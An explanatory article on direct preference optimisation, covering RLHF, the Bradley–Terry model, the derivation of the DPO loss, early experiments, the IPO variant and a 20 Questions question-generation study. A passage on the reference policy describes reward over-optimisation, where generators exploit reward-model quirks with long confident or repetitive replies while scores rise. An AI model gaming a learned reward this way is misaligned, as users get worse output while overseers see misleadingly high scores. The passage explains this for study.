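# Direct preference optimisation for steering generators: the DPO loss and its use beyond chat responses

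## What it means to train a generator on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generative model on pairs of outputs for the same input, in which a person or program has marked one output as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text and tested it on controlling the sentiment of passages, on summaries and on single replies in a dialogue. Researchers have since used it on models that generate exam questions, follow-up questions for patients, practice problems and images. Its appeal is mostly practical. Developers were already training chatbots on human comparisons with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and DPO pursues the same objective with fewer parts. Nearly everything in DPO comes from RLHF, so this section starts there.

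### The probability of a whole output

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, build the probability of a complete text from these steps with the chain rule of probability. For an input x and an output y of n tokens, it is

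π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an output probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in turn, the whole output has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The symbol π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the input is the situation, and the entire output counts as one action. A generator is a model viewed this way, as a probability distribution over outputs given an input.

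Products of this kind shrink quickly as the output gets longer. An output of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Its natural logarithm is about −139, which the computer can store easily. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum, with one term per token, and the ratio of two probabilities into a difference. The latter is useful in preference training, which repeatedly compares the probability of one output under two models. A very low log-probability usually reflects the output's length rather than poor quality.

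### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

The simplest way to steer a generator is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect inputs paired with good outputs and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began this way when they built InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard for chatbots. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good outputs for about 13,000 prompts.

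SFT provides examples of what to produce but no information about what makes another output worse. If a dataset contains one good summary of an article, training raises the probability of that summary and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of all the others. But the data doesn't distinguish an equally good summary in different words from one that reverses the article's meaning, because neither is in the dataset. How far the probability of each falls depends on how the network generalises.

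Imitation has a related problem when the training examples vary in quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A useful model should have some representation of the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Somebody also has to write the demonstrations, and Xiao and Zhu point out that qualities such as tone and style are hard to put into explicit examples, and that people can often recognise good behaviour they would struggle to demonstrate. Asking annotators for a score out of ten is not much easier, because they must all agree on a standard and apply it consistently. Asking them which of two outputs is better avoids most of these problems.

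### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of an input x, a chosen output y_w (the winner) and a rejected output y_l (the loser). The pair of answers below condenses an example from Xiao and Zhu, who show a possible ranking of four replies to one request. The pair of questions is invented.

| | Input | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | How can I live a more environmentally friendly life? | Switch from a car to an electric vehicle or a bicycle. | Go off-grid, with your own power supply and rainwater. |
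| Two questions | Write a question that tests whether a pupil understands the phases of the Moon. | When people on Earth see a full Moon, what would the Earth look like from the Moon? | What do we call the Moon when its whole disc is lit? |

DPO treats preference data the same way whether the outputs are chat responses or other text, such as questions. Each example consists of an input, two token strings and a label marking the preferred one, and the generator can assign a probability to a question as readily as to an answer. The format does not require the chosen output to answer anything, or even to be true.

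A preference label records which output was preferred, but not why. In the Moon example, answering the preferred question requires reasoning about where the Sun is, while answering the other requires knowing a piece of vocabulary. The pair doesn't state this reason, so a generator can learn it only from many pairs that differ in the same way. A different judge may also have different reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts a blunt reply to someone panicking about a presentation, which amounts to "practise and stop overthinking", with a warm reply that includes a short plan for the evening. Most people would probably choose the warm reply, but a developer who wants a terse assistant could label the pair the other way round, and training would run just as smoothly.

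Rankings provide many preference pairs for relatively little labelling effort. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from pairwise preferences, a training method needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An output of strength 3 therefore beats an output of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons.

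It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which in this field goes by the name of reward, r. The model then becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one output has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the output with the higher reward is preferred with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and adding the same constant to the reward of every output for an input does not change these probabilities. The derivation of the DPO loss later relies on this property.

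The model correctly treats preferences as noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. But the model also makes strong assumptions. If A leads B by one unit of reward and B leads C by one, then A must lead C by two and win about 88% of the time, so the model cannot represent circular preferences. A single reward also cannot distinguish a population whose members each waver from one split into two firm camps, if the overall percentages match. Lambert regards the model as an approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

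### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF starts from a generator that has already gone through SFT, and then learns from preferences in two stages.

In the first stage, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes an input and an output and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from an SFT model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the network to return a score instead. For each preference pair the loss is

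−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss is the negative log-probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the labeller's choice. It is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen output one unit higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it one unit lower. Minimising the average loss pushes the scores towards the labellers' ordering.

Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for this stage. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. They also split the labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on about 72% of the time, which is about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. They predicted the choices of the group left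 out about 70% of the time.

The second stage trains the generator to produce outputs that score well. The objective is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over inputs from a dataset and the outputs the generator produces for them. Sampling tokens is a discrete step, so developers cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the generator's parameters. They use reinforcement learning instead. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage, which needed inputs but no further human labels.

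The preference stages improved on SFT. When labellers compared outputs, they ranked the models trained with RLHF first, then the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and the original GPT-3 last. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Why there is a reference policy

The other term in the objective compares the generator with a reference policy, π_ref, which is a frozen model that does not change during training. InstructGPT used the SFT model for this, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same choice as its example. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

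KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over outputs y from the generator

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The setting β fixes the price of moving away.

Suppose only two outputs are possible, with rewards 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The expected reward is 1.5. Shifting the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 raises it to 1.9, a gain of 0.4, and produces a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference. The penalty is β times this divergence. It is about 0.04 when β is 0.1, far less than the gain, and about 0.37 when β is 1, only slightly less than the gain. When β is 2, the penalty is about 0.74, so the shift is worse than keeping the reference policy.

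Training penalises the generator for moving away from the SFT model because the reward model measures quality only roughly. The reward model has been trained on comparisons between outputs that came mostly from the SFT model or something close to it. Its scores are unreliable for outputs very different from those, and an optimiser that searches for high scores will find outputs it overrates. Lambert describes generators that drift into long, confident replies which are no more helpful, or that repeat rare tokens because of some quirk in the reward model. The score keeps rising while the quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

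Lambert also describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that shows the effect. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a generator against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other.

The KL term counteracts this. Because it is averaged over the generator's own outputs, the penalty is largest when the generator gives substantial probability to text that is very unlikely under the reference policy, which is where the reward model is least reliable. Rafailov and colleagues add that the term also preserves variety, since a generator trained only to maximise reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring output for each input. An exam-question generator, for example, could produce the same question every time it received the same input.

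The penalty slows over-optimisation but does not eliminate it. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned approximation. The penalty also keeps the generator close to the reference policy even if that policy has faults, so the choice of reference affects the result.

### What RLHF costs

RLHF needs a separate reward model, which developers must train, check and keep in memory. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter generator, to save computation and because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. PPO also adds a value function network, which estimates how much reward to expect. The reinforcement learning stage involves a generator, a reference policy, a reward model and a value function.

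It also requires sampling during training. The objective depends on the outputs the generator currently produces, which change as its parameters change, so the system has to keep generating new outputs, token by token, and scoring them. This is slow and takes a lot of compute. SFT has no such step because it uses a stored dataset. However, Xiao and Zhu note that sampling lets training explore outputs beyond the labelled data and find good ones.

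Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to remove both burdens. It keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the frozen reference policy. It trains the generator directly on stored preference pairs, using a loss much like the one used to train a reward model.

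## The DPO loss, its derivation and first experiments

RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then searches for the generator that scores best on it while staying close to the reference policy. In theory, a short formula gives the exact solution to this search for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues based DPO on rearranging that formula to give the reward function for which a particular generator would be best. Since every generator implies a reward function in this way, developers can fit the implied function to the preference pairs without training a separate reward model.

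### The best generator for a given reward

Take the RLHF objective for a single input x. The expected reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the generator's own outputs, so they fit into one average. The task is to maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ] over outputs y from the generator

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. The reward term becomes −r(x, y)/β, which equals −log e^(r(x, y)/β), and the two logarithms combine:

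minimise the average of log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The denominator is the reference policy's probability for an output, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. But these products don't add up to one over all outputs, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function, or normalising constant:

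Z(x) = sum over all outputs y of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The resulting distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the input, the reward function and the reference policy, but not on the generator, so changing the generator affects only the KL term. That term is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best generator is π* itself.

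The earlier example had two possible outputs with rewards 2 and 1, and a reference policy that gave each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the formula multiplies these probabilities by e² and e¹, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 after normalisation. With β = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.38. With β = 0.1 the better output gets more than 0.9999, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is so small.

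Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to earlier work. It is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ outputs of exactly 200 tokens.

### From the generator back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

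The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for outputs that are more probable under the generator than under the reference policy, and negative for outputs that are less probable. In the two-output example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) ≈ −0.62. Adding log Z(x) ≈ 1.62 to each gives the original rewards of 2 and 1.

The troublesome Z(x) is still there, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs in a preference pair belong to the same input, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

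r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log (π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

In the example, 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, which is the true difference in reward, and the calculation didn't need Z(x) at all.

The last step is to replace π*, which nobody knows, with the generator in training, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. The right-hand side is then the margin. Putting it into the loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

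L_DPO = −average of log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

The loss is an average over the stored preference pairs. Computing it for one pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each output under each of the two models, and no sampling. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, this cuts peak memory use by about half.

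Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent in this form, provided the reference policy gives every output a probability above zero. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the input, because they then predict the same preferences and have the same best generator. Each family of equivalent functions contains exactly one implicit reward. The same argument works for full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists.

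This result concerns exact optima and assumes a generator that can represent any distribution. A real network fits a finite set of pairs approximately, and a separate reward model trained on the same pairs might generalise differently to unseen outputs.

### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest, in reverse. By the chain rule, the gradient is

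−β × average of [ w × (∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)) ]

where w = σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. The weight w determines how hard it pushes. When the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, w lies between 0.5 and 1. As the chosen output pulls ahead, w shrinks towards zero. The reference policy is frozen and has no gradient of its own, so it influences the direction of training only through these weights.

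The weight is important because it helps prevent damage to the generator's language. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of chosen outputs and lowers that of rejected ones without such a weight. On summaries of Reddit posts, unlikelihood training produced a model that repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted method can keep lowering that of the rejected output long after the pair is in the right order, and this can damage the generator's language.

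The same formula has a drawback when an annotator labels a pair the wrong way round. A generator that has learned the right order from other pairs will have a negative margin on this one, so the mistaken pair gets a large weight.

### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference policy gives the chosen output a log-probability of −40 and the rejected output −38, which makes the rejected output e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the chosen one. Training usually starts with the generator as a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero. The margin is then zero for every pair, whatever its log-probabilities, so the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693 and the weight is 0.5.

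After some training, the generator gives the chosen output −38 and the rejected output −41. The implicit rewards are

- chosen: 0.1 × (−38 − (−40)) = 0.2
- rejected: 0.1 × (−41 − (−38)) = −0.3

so the margin is 0.5. The loss has fallen to 0.474, and the weight to 0.378. The table adds two other states the generator might have reached instead.

| Generator's log-probability, chosen | Generator's log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
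|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 (start) | −38 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −38 | −41 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −45 | −33 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −35 | −63 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

In the second row, the chosen output has become about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected output about a twentieth as probable, yet the loss has fallen by less than a third because β is small. With β = 1, the same changes would give a margin of 5 and a weight of about 0.007, so training on this pair would almost stop. A larger β therefore keeps the generator closer to the reference policy, as it does in RLHF, but here it does so by making the gradient shrink faster as the margin grows.

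The loss depends on how the two log-probabilities have changed relative to each other, so it can be low in some surprising cases. At −39.5 and −38.5 the margin is positive, at 0.1, although the rejected output is still more probable under the generator. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that even a generator that gets every pair right by DPO's measure has only shifted the odds towards the preferred outputs, compared with the reference policy. At −45 and −48 the margin is 0.5, as in the second row, although the chosen output has become less probable than it was at the start.

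### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

The first task was to write positive continuations of film reviews, given the first 2 to 8 tokens of reviews from IMDb, a film website. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on IMDb reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. An existing sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and comparing every two of the four gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. The classifier also served as the true reward, so the researchers knew exactly what the generator should maximise, which is usually unknown.

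A method can get more reward by moving further from the reference policy, so a fair comparison has to include both reward and KL divergence from that policy. The researchers did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, including β values from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and measured both quantities every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of on a learned reward model. Both methods have the same objective, so the gap must come from how well each one optimises it. This is the cleanest of the three experiments, but it also uses the easiest task.

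The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using preference pairs that people had labelled for an earlier OpenAI project. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with ones that people had written. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the most probable token is always chosen, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, which was PPO's best result. At high temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's results got much worse and DPO's held up better. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone hardly improved on the starting model.

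The researchers then had both generators summarise news articles, which neither had seen in training. At temperature zero, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. So both did a lot worse on unfamiliar material, but DPO still did better than PPO.

The third task was replying to a single message from a user, with data from Anthropic's collection of 170,000 dialogues. No suitable SFT model existed, so the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the chosen replies to serve as the reference policy. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally practical method whose replies beat the dataset's chosen replies. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scores highest, which takes much more computation. The comparison with PPO is weak on this task because the researchers used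 a publicly available PPO model and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia without fine-tuning.

Much of this evidence depends on GPT-4's judgement, which the researchers checked against human judgements of the summaries. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 responses. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but favoured PPO's when the prompt simply asked which summary covered the important points better, choosing DPO's only 47% of the time. With the first prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time on this comparison, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%), so the researchers used that prompt for their main results.

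They did no such check on the dialogue task, and one of their printed examples is a bit worrying. GPT-4 preferred a DPO reply about the American civil rights movement for its detail, although the reply described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time. The experiments make a good case that DPO could match PPO at this scale with a much simpler training setup, but they are weaker evidence that its outputs were better in ways a careful reader would care about.

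### When preferences are nearly certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found that, in theory, the KL penalty fails when one output always beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output that wins 99.3% of comparisons has a reward about 5 higher than its rival's. For an output that always wins, the difference would have to be infinite. The optimal generator then gives the losing output a probability of zero for every value of β, because an infinite difference in reward outweighs any finite penalty.

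Few preferences are unanimous, but most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, which can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer one output, a single annotator will most likely choose it, and the data will not reflect the 20% who disagree. The DPO loss for a single pair, considered in isolation, has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it.

Standard RLHF has the same problem in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because reward models never fit the data perfectly. Developers regularise them, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

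Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of winning, which can grow without limit, with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss is

L_IPO = average of (h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the margin divided by β, in other words the change in the log-probability gap between the two outputs since the start of training. Instead of pushing the gap ever wider, IPO aims for a fixed value. With β = 0.1, that value is 5. In the worked example above, the gap goes from −2 to +3, a change of exactly 5, so the IPO loss is zero at that point and training on the pair would stop. If other pairs happened to push the gap further, the IPO loss would pull it back. DPO at the same point still has a weight of 0.378 and keeps pushing.

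The difference is clearest for a pair that many people have labelled. The table gives the value of h that minimises each loss when β = 0.1 and the dataset contains only that pair.

| Share of people preferring the chosen output | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in tiny simulations. In one, the generator chose among three actions, and the data contained one comparison for each pair, which together gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top-ranked action at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

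IPO also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair. When each pair has one label, the target margin is one half whether the chosen output is barely or obviously better, which is too large for close pairs and too small for clear ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO's regularisation is weaker than it looks because IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities. Both probabilities can drift far from the reference policy while the ratio stays on target.

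It is harder to say how much the original objection matters in practice. The mathematics is right, but it describes the result of training forever on data that a model could fit perfectly. Real runs usually make only a few passes over the data at a low learning rate, and one network has to fit all the pairs at once. In the film-review experiment, the labels were deterministic because the classifier always picked the continuation with the higher score, yet DPO still achieved high reward at a low KL divergence, at least at some points in training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. After several years of variants of this kind, Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters much less than the base model and the data.

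Wills and colleagues study another limitation of the Bradley–Terry model. Besides the circular preferences noted in the previous section, it cannot represent many consistent ones. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. No assignment of rewards fits all three figures, because rewards that fit the first two imply that A beats C about 88% of the time. A larger network doesn't help, because the limitation comes from giving each output a single score. RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same limitation.

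### What the outputs have to be

The derivation requires only that the output y has a probability and a reward, so y does not have to be an answer. Two of the three tasks in the first experiments were continuing reviews and summarising posts, rather than chat. Rafailov and colleagues suggested applying DPO to generative models for other kinds of data in future work.

To use DPO, developers need to be able to compute the probability of a given output under both the generator and the reference policy. This is easy for text, because the chain rule gives the exact probability from the token probabilities. Many image generators don't provide the probability of a finished image in any usable form, so researchers have had to find substitutes. Developers also need access to the model's probabilities and parameters, so they cannot run DPO themselves on a model they can reach only by sending it prompts.

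The second requirement is that both outputs in a pair belong to the same input, because the partition function cancels only when it is the same for both. Suppose a developer pairs a good question written for a passage about the Moon with a poor question written for a passage about tides. The two rewards now contain different values of β log Z(x), so their difference includes a leftover term that nobody can compute. The software would still compute a loss, but that loss would no longer correspond to the RLHF objective. For a question generator, each pair should therefore contain two questions written from the same passage or instruction, and the judge should compare them as responses to that shared input.

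The DPO loss is the same whether the labels come from a classifier, as they did for the film reviews, or from people, as they did for the summaries.

### DPO in post-training by 2026

Lambert recalls that developers took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked for DPO, after which it spread quickly among open models. By late 2024 a common open recipe was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

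In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 discussion between Lambert and a former colleague, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the training recipes of leading models after DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Developers now mostly build preferences into the reward for large-scale reinforcement learning. In several 2026 recipes, developers also train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then train a single general model to imitate them.

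DPO remains common where simplicity matters more. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses it more to improve benchmark performance beyond what SFT achieved than to match human taste. The DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model from November, describes a single pass of DPO after the model had learned from a larger one, with each implicit reward averaged over the length of the output. In Lambert's summary, DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and most large labs have the engineers to do something more complicated.

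*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten technical reports on leading image generation systems from the year to April 2026. It found that developers had, by contrast, converged on combining DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in the final training stage.

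## Questions that gain the most information

In the film-review experiment, a sentiment classifier chose the better output in each pair. When the outputs are questions, a formula can sometimes make the choice. Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used one to train a model to play 20 Questions, a game in which one player asks yes/no questions to identify an item the other has in mind. In their version the questioner starts with a list of candidates, so a program can calculate, before anyone answers a question, how much it should narrow the list.

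### Expected information gain

The calculation measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If n candidates are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, so a list of eight has 3 bits. Expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy before a question minus the average entropy after its answer:

EIG = log₂ n − [ (n_yes / n) × log₂ n_yes + (n_no / n) × log₂ n_no ]

Here n_yes and n_no are the numbers of candidates for which the answer would be yes and no. An empty group adds nothing.

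In one of the games, the candidates are elk, fox, hamster, buffalo, chicken, robin, starling and partridge. They are equally likely, so the entropy starts at 3 bits. "Is it a bird?" leaves four candidates whatever the answer, which reduces the entropy to 2 bits, a gain of 1 bit. "Is it a fox?" leaves one candidate with probability 1/8 and seven with probability 7/8. The average remaining entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits. A yes/no answer provides at most 1 bit on average. A player who always halved the list would name the target in three or four questions.

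### How one model made the preference pairs

Mazzaccara and colleagues built 10,000 games from 66 everyday concepts. Each game had eight candidates, four from each of two categories, such as birds and mammals. Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open model from 2023, played every role. As questioner, it proposed a question. As annotator, it answered that question for each candidate, and these answers gave the split and therefore the EIG. As answerer, it received the secret target and answered the question.

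At each point in a game, the questioner kept proposing questions until one split the candidates evenly. That question became the chosen output, and the earlier attempts with an expected information gain below 0.8 became rejected ones. The chosen question and its answer then joined the dialogue, and the search began again. Both outputs in a pair had the same input, as the DPO derivation requires, and both were on-policy, since the model being trained had written them. The process took about four days on a consumer graphics card and yielded 55,000 pairs without human labels.

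The 0.8 threshold is stricter than it looks. With eight candidates, only five kinds of split are possible:

| Split | EIG | Use in a preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4/4 | 1 | chosen |
| 3/5 | 0.95 | none |
| 2/6 | 0.81 | none |
| 1/7 | 0.54 | rejected |
| 0/8 | 0 | rejected |

Only questions that split the candidates evenly enter the dialogue, so the next turn has four candidates and the one after that has two. With four candidates, a question that separates one from the other three gains 0.81 bits, again just above the threshold, so a rejected question must have the same answer for all four. With two candidates, a question either separates them or gains nothing. Every rejected question after the first turn therefore gains no information. The training pairs contrast ideal questions with very poor ones, and never a good question with a slightly better one.

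### Results against the untrained model and SFT

The researchers compared three questioners: the untrained model, one trained with SFT on dialogues made up entirely of even splits, and one trained with DPO on the pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo now gave the answers. A game counted as a success if the questioner named the target within 20 questions in its first dialogue.

Each of the three main test sets had 90 games with eight candidates. INLG used new concepts from familiar categories, Things added categories such as professions and buildings, and Celebrities contained only famous people.

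| Test set | Questioner | Success | Questions per won game | Average EIG in won games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLG | Untrained | 56.7% | 7.1 | 0.34 |
| | SFT | 46.6% | 4.6 | 0.41 |
| | DPO | 68.9% | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| Things | Untrained | 51.1% | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| | SFT | 42.2% | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 61.1% | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities | Untrained | 71.1% | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| | SFT | 46.7% | 5.5 | 0.39 |
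| | DPO | 72.2% | 5.1 | 0.47 |

The DPO-trained model won 11 more games than the untrained model on INLG, nine more on Things and one more on Celebrities. With 90 games in each set, luck could explain a fair part of these gains. The DPO-trained model also used about two fewer questions per game won. This difference was more consistent, and it appeared even on Celebrities, though celebrities are very different from the animals and vegetables in the training data.

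The SFT model asked fewer and more informative questions than the untrained model, but won less often on all three sets. The last two columns cover only games that the questioner won, so a model that wins only the easier games can look efficient. One possible reason for the lower win rate is that the SFT data contained no examples of poor questions. Another is that the SFT loss covered the whole text of each game, so the model also learned to predict the answers, which a questioner never has to write. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences rather than by imitation.

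The effect of DPO is clearest in games where the first answer was "no". In the game with four birds and four mammals, both models began by asking whether the target was a bird. After a "no", the untrained model asked whether it was a mammal, which gained no information. The DPO model asked whether it was a large hoofed animal, which separated the elk and buffalo from the fox and hamster.

Across INLG, 74% of the untrained model's questions after a "no" had zero EIG, compared with 62% for the DPO model. After a "yes", the two models hardly differed. The pairing rule probably explains the improvement, since every rejected question after the first turn had zero EIG. The DPO model's rate is still high, given that it was trained on 55,000 examples of how to avoid such questions.

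### Larger candidate sets

Mazzaccara and colleagues also tested lists longer than any in training. With 16 candidates, success rose from 44.4% to 51.1%, and the number of questions per won game fell from 9.5 to 6.3.

The BigBench set had 29 games with 29 candidates each, including abstract ones such as jealousy and representative democracy. DPO raised the success rate from 17.2% (five wins) to 31.0% (nine wins), but average EIG fell from 0.31 to 0.28. The fall may come largely from which games entered the average, since only wins were counted. The DPO model won three games with abstract targets, while the untrained model won one. The DPO model's abstract wins were slow, averaging 10.3 questions, with an EIG of 0.24. For concrete targets, its EIG was slightly higher than the untrained model's.

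Average EIG is also an awkward measure when lists differ in length. Naming a single candidate has an EIG of 0.22 bits with 29 candidates left, 0.54 with eight and 1 with two. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) therefore divides EIG by the uncertainty remaining at that turn, to get the fraction of that uncertainty the question is expected to remove.

### What the formula needs

Calculating expected information gain (EIG) requires a complete list of the user's possible states and their probabilities. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) argues that nobody can define these in open-ended settings such as medicine, so the gain cannot be calculated directly. Its method instead infers from expert dialogues what information the experts were seeking.

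The formula as used here also assumes equally likely candidates and yes/no answers. Some questions, such as "Is it living?" when the target is a dinosaur, don't have a clear yes/no answer. An open question such as "What is it used for?" could in principle separate all eight candidates at once and gain 3 bits, but the annotator had no way to record that.

The labels also depend on the model's own knowledge. If it answers correctly for each candidate 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all eight answers to a question right only 66% of the time. If it consistently gets a fact wrong, training will favour questions that seem to split the list evenly only because of that error. The tests are somewhat reassuring, because the gains persisted when a different model gave the answers.

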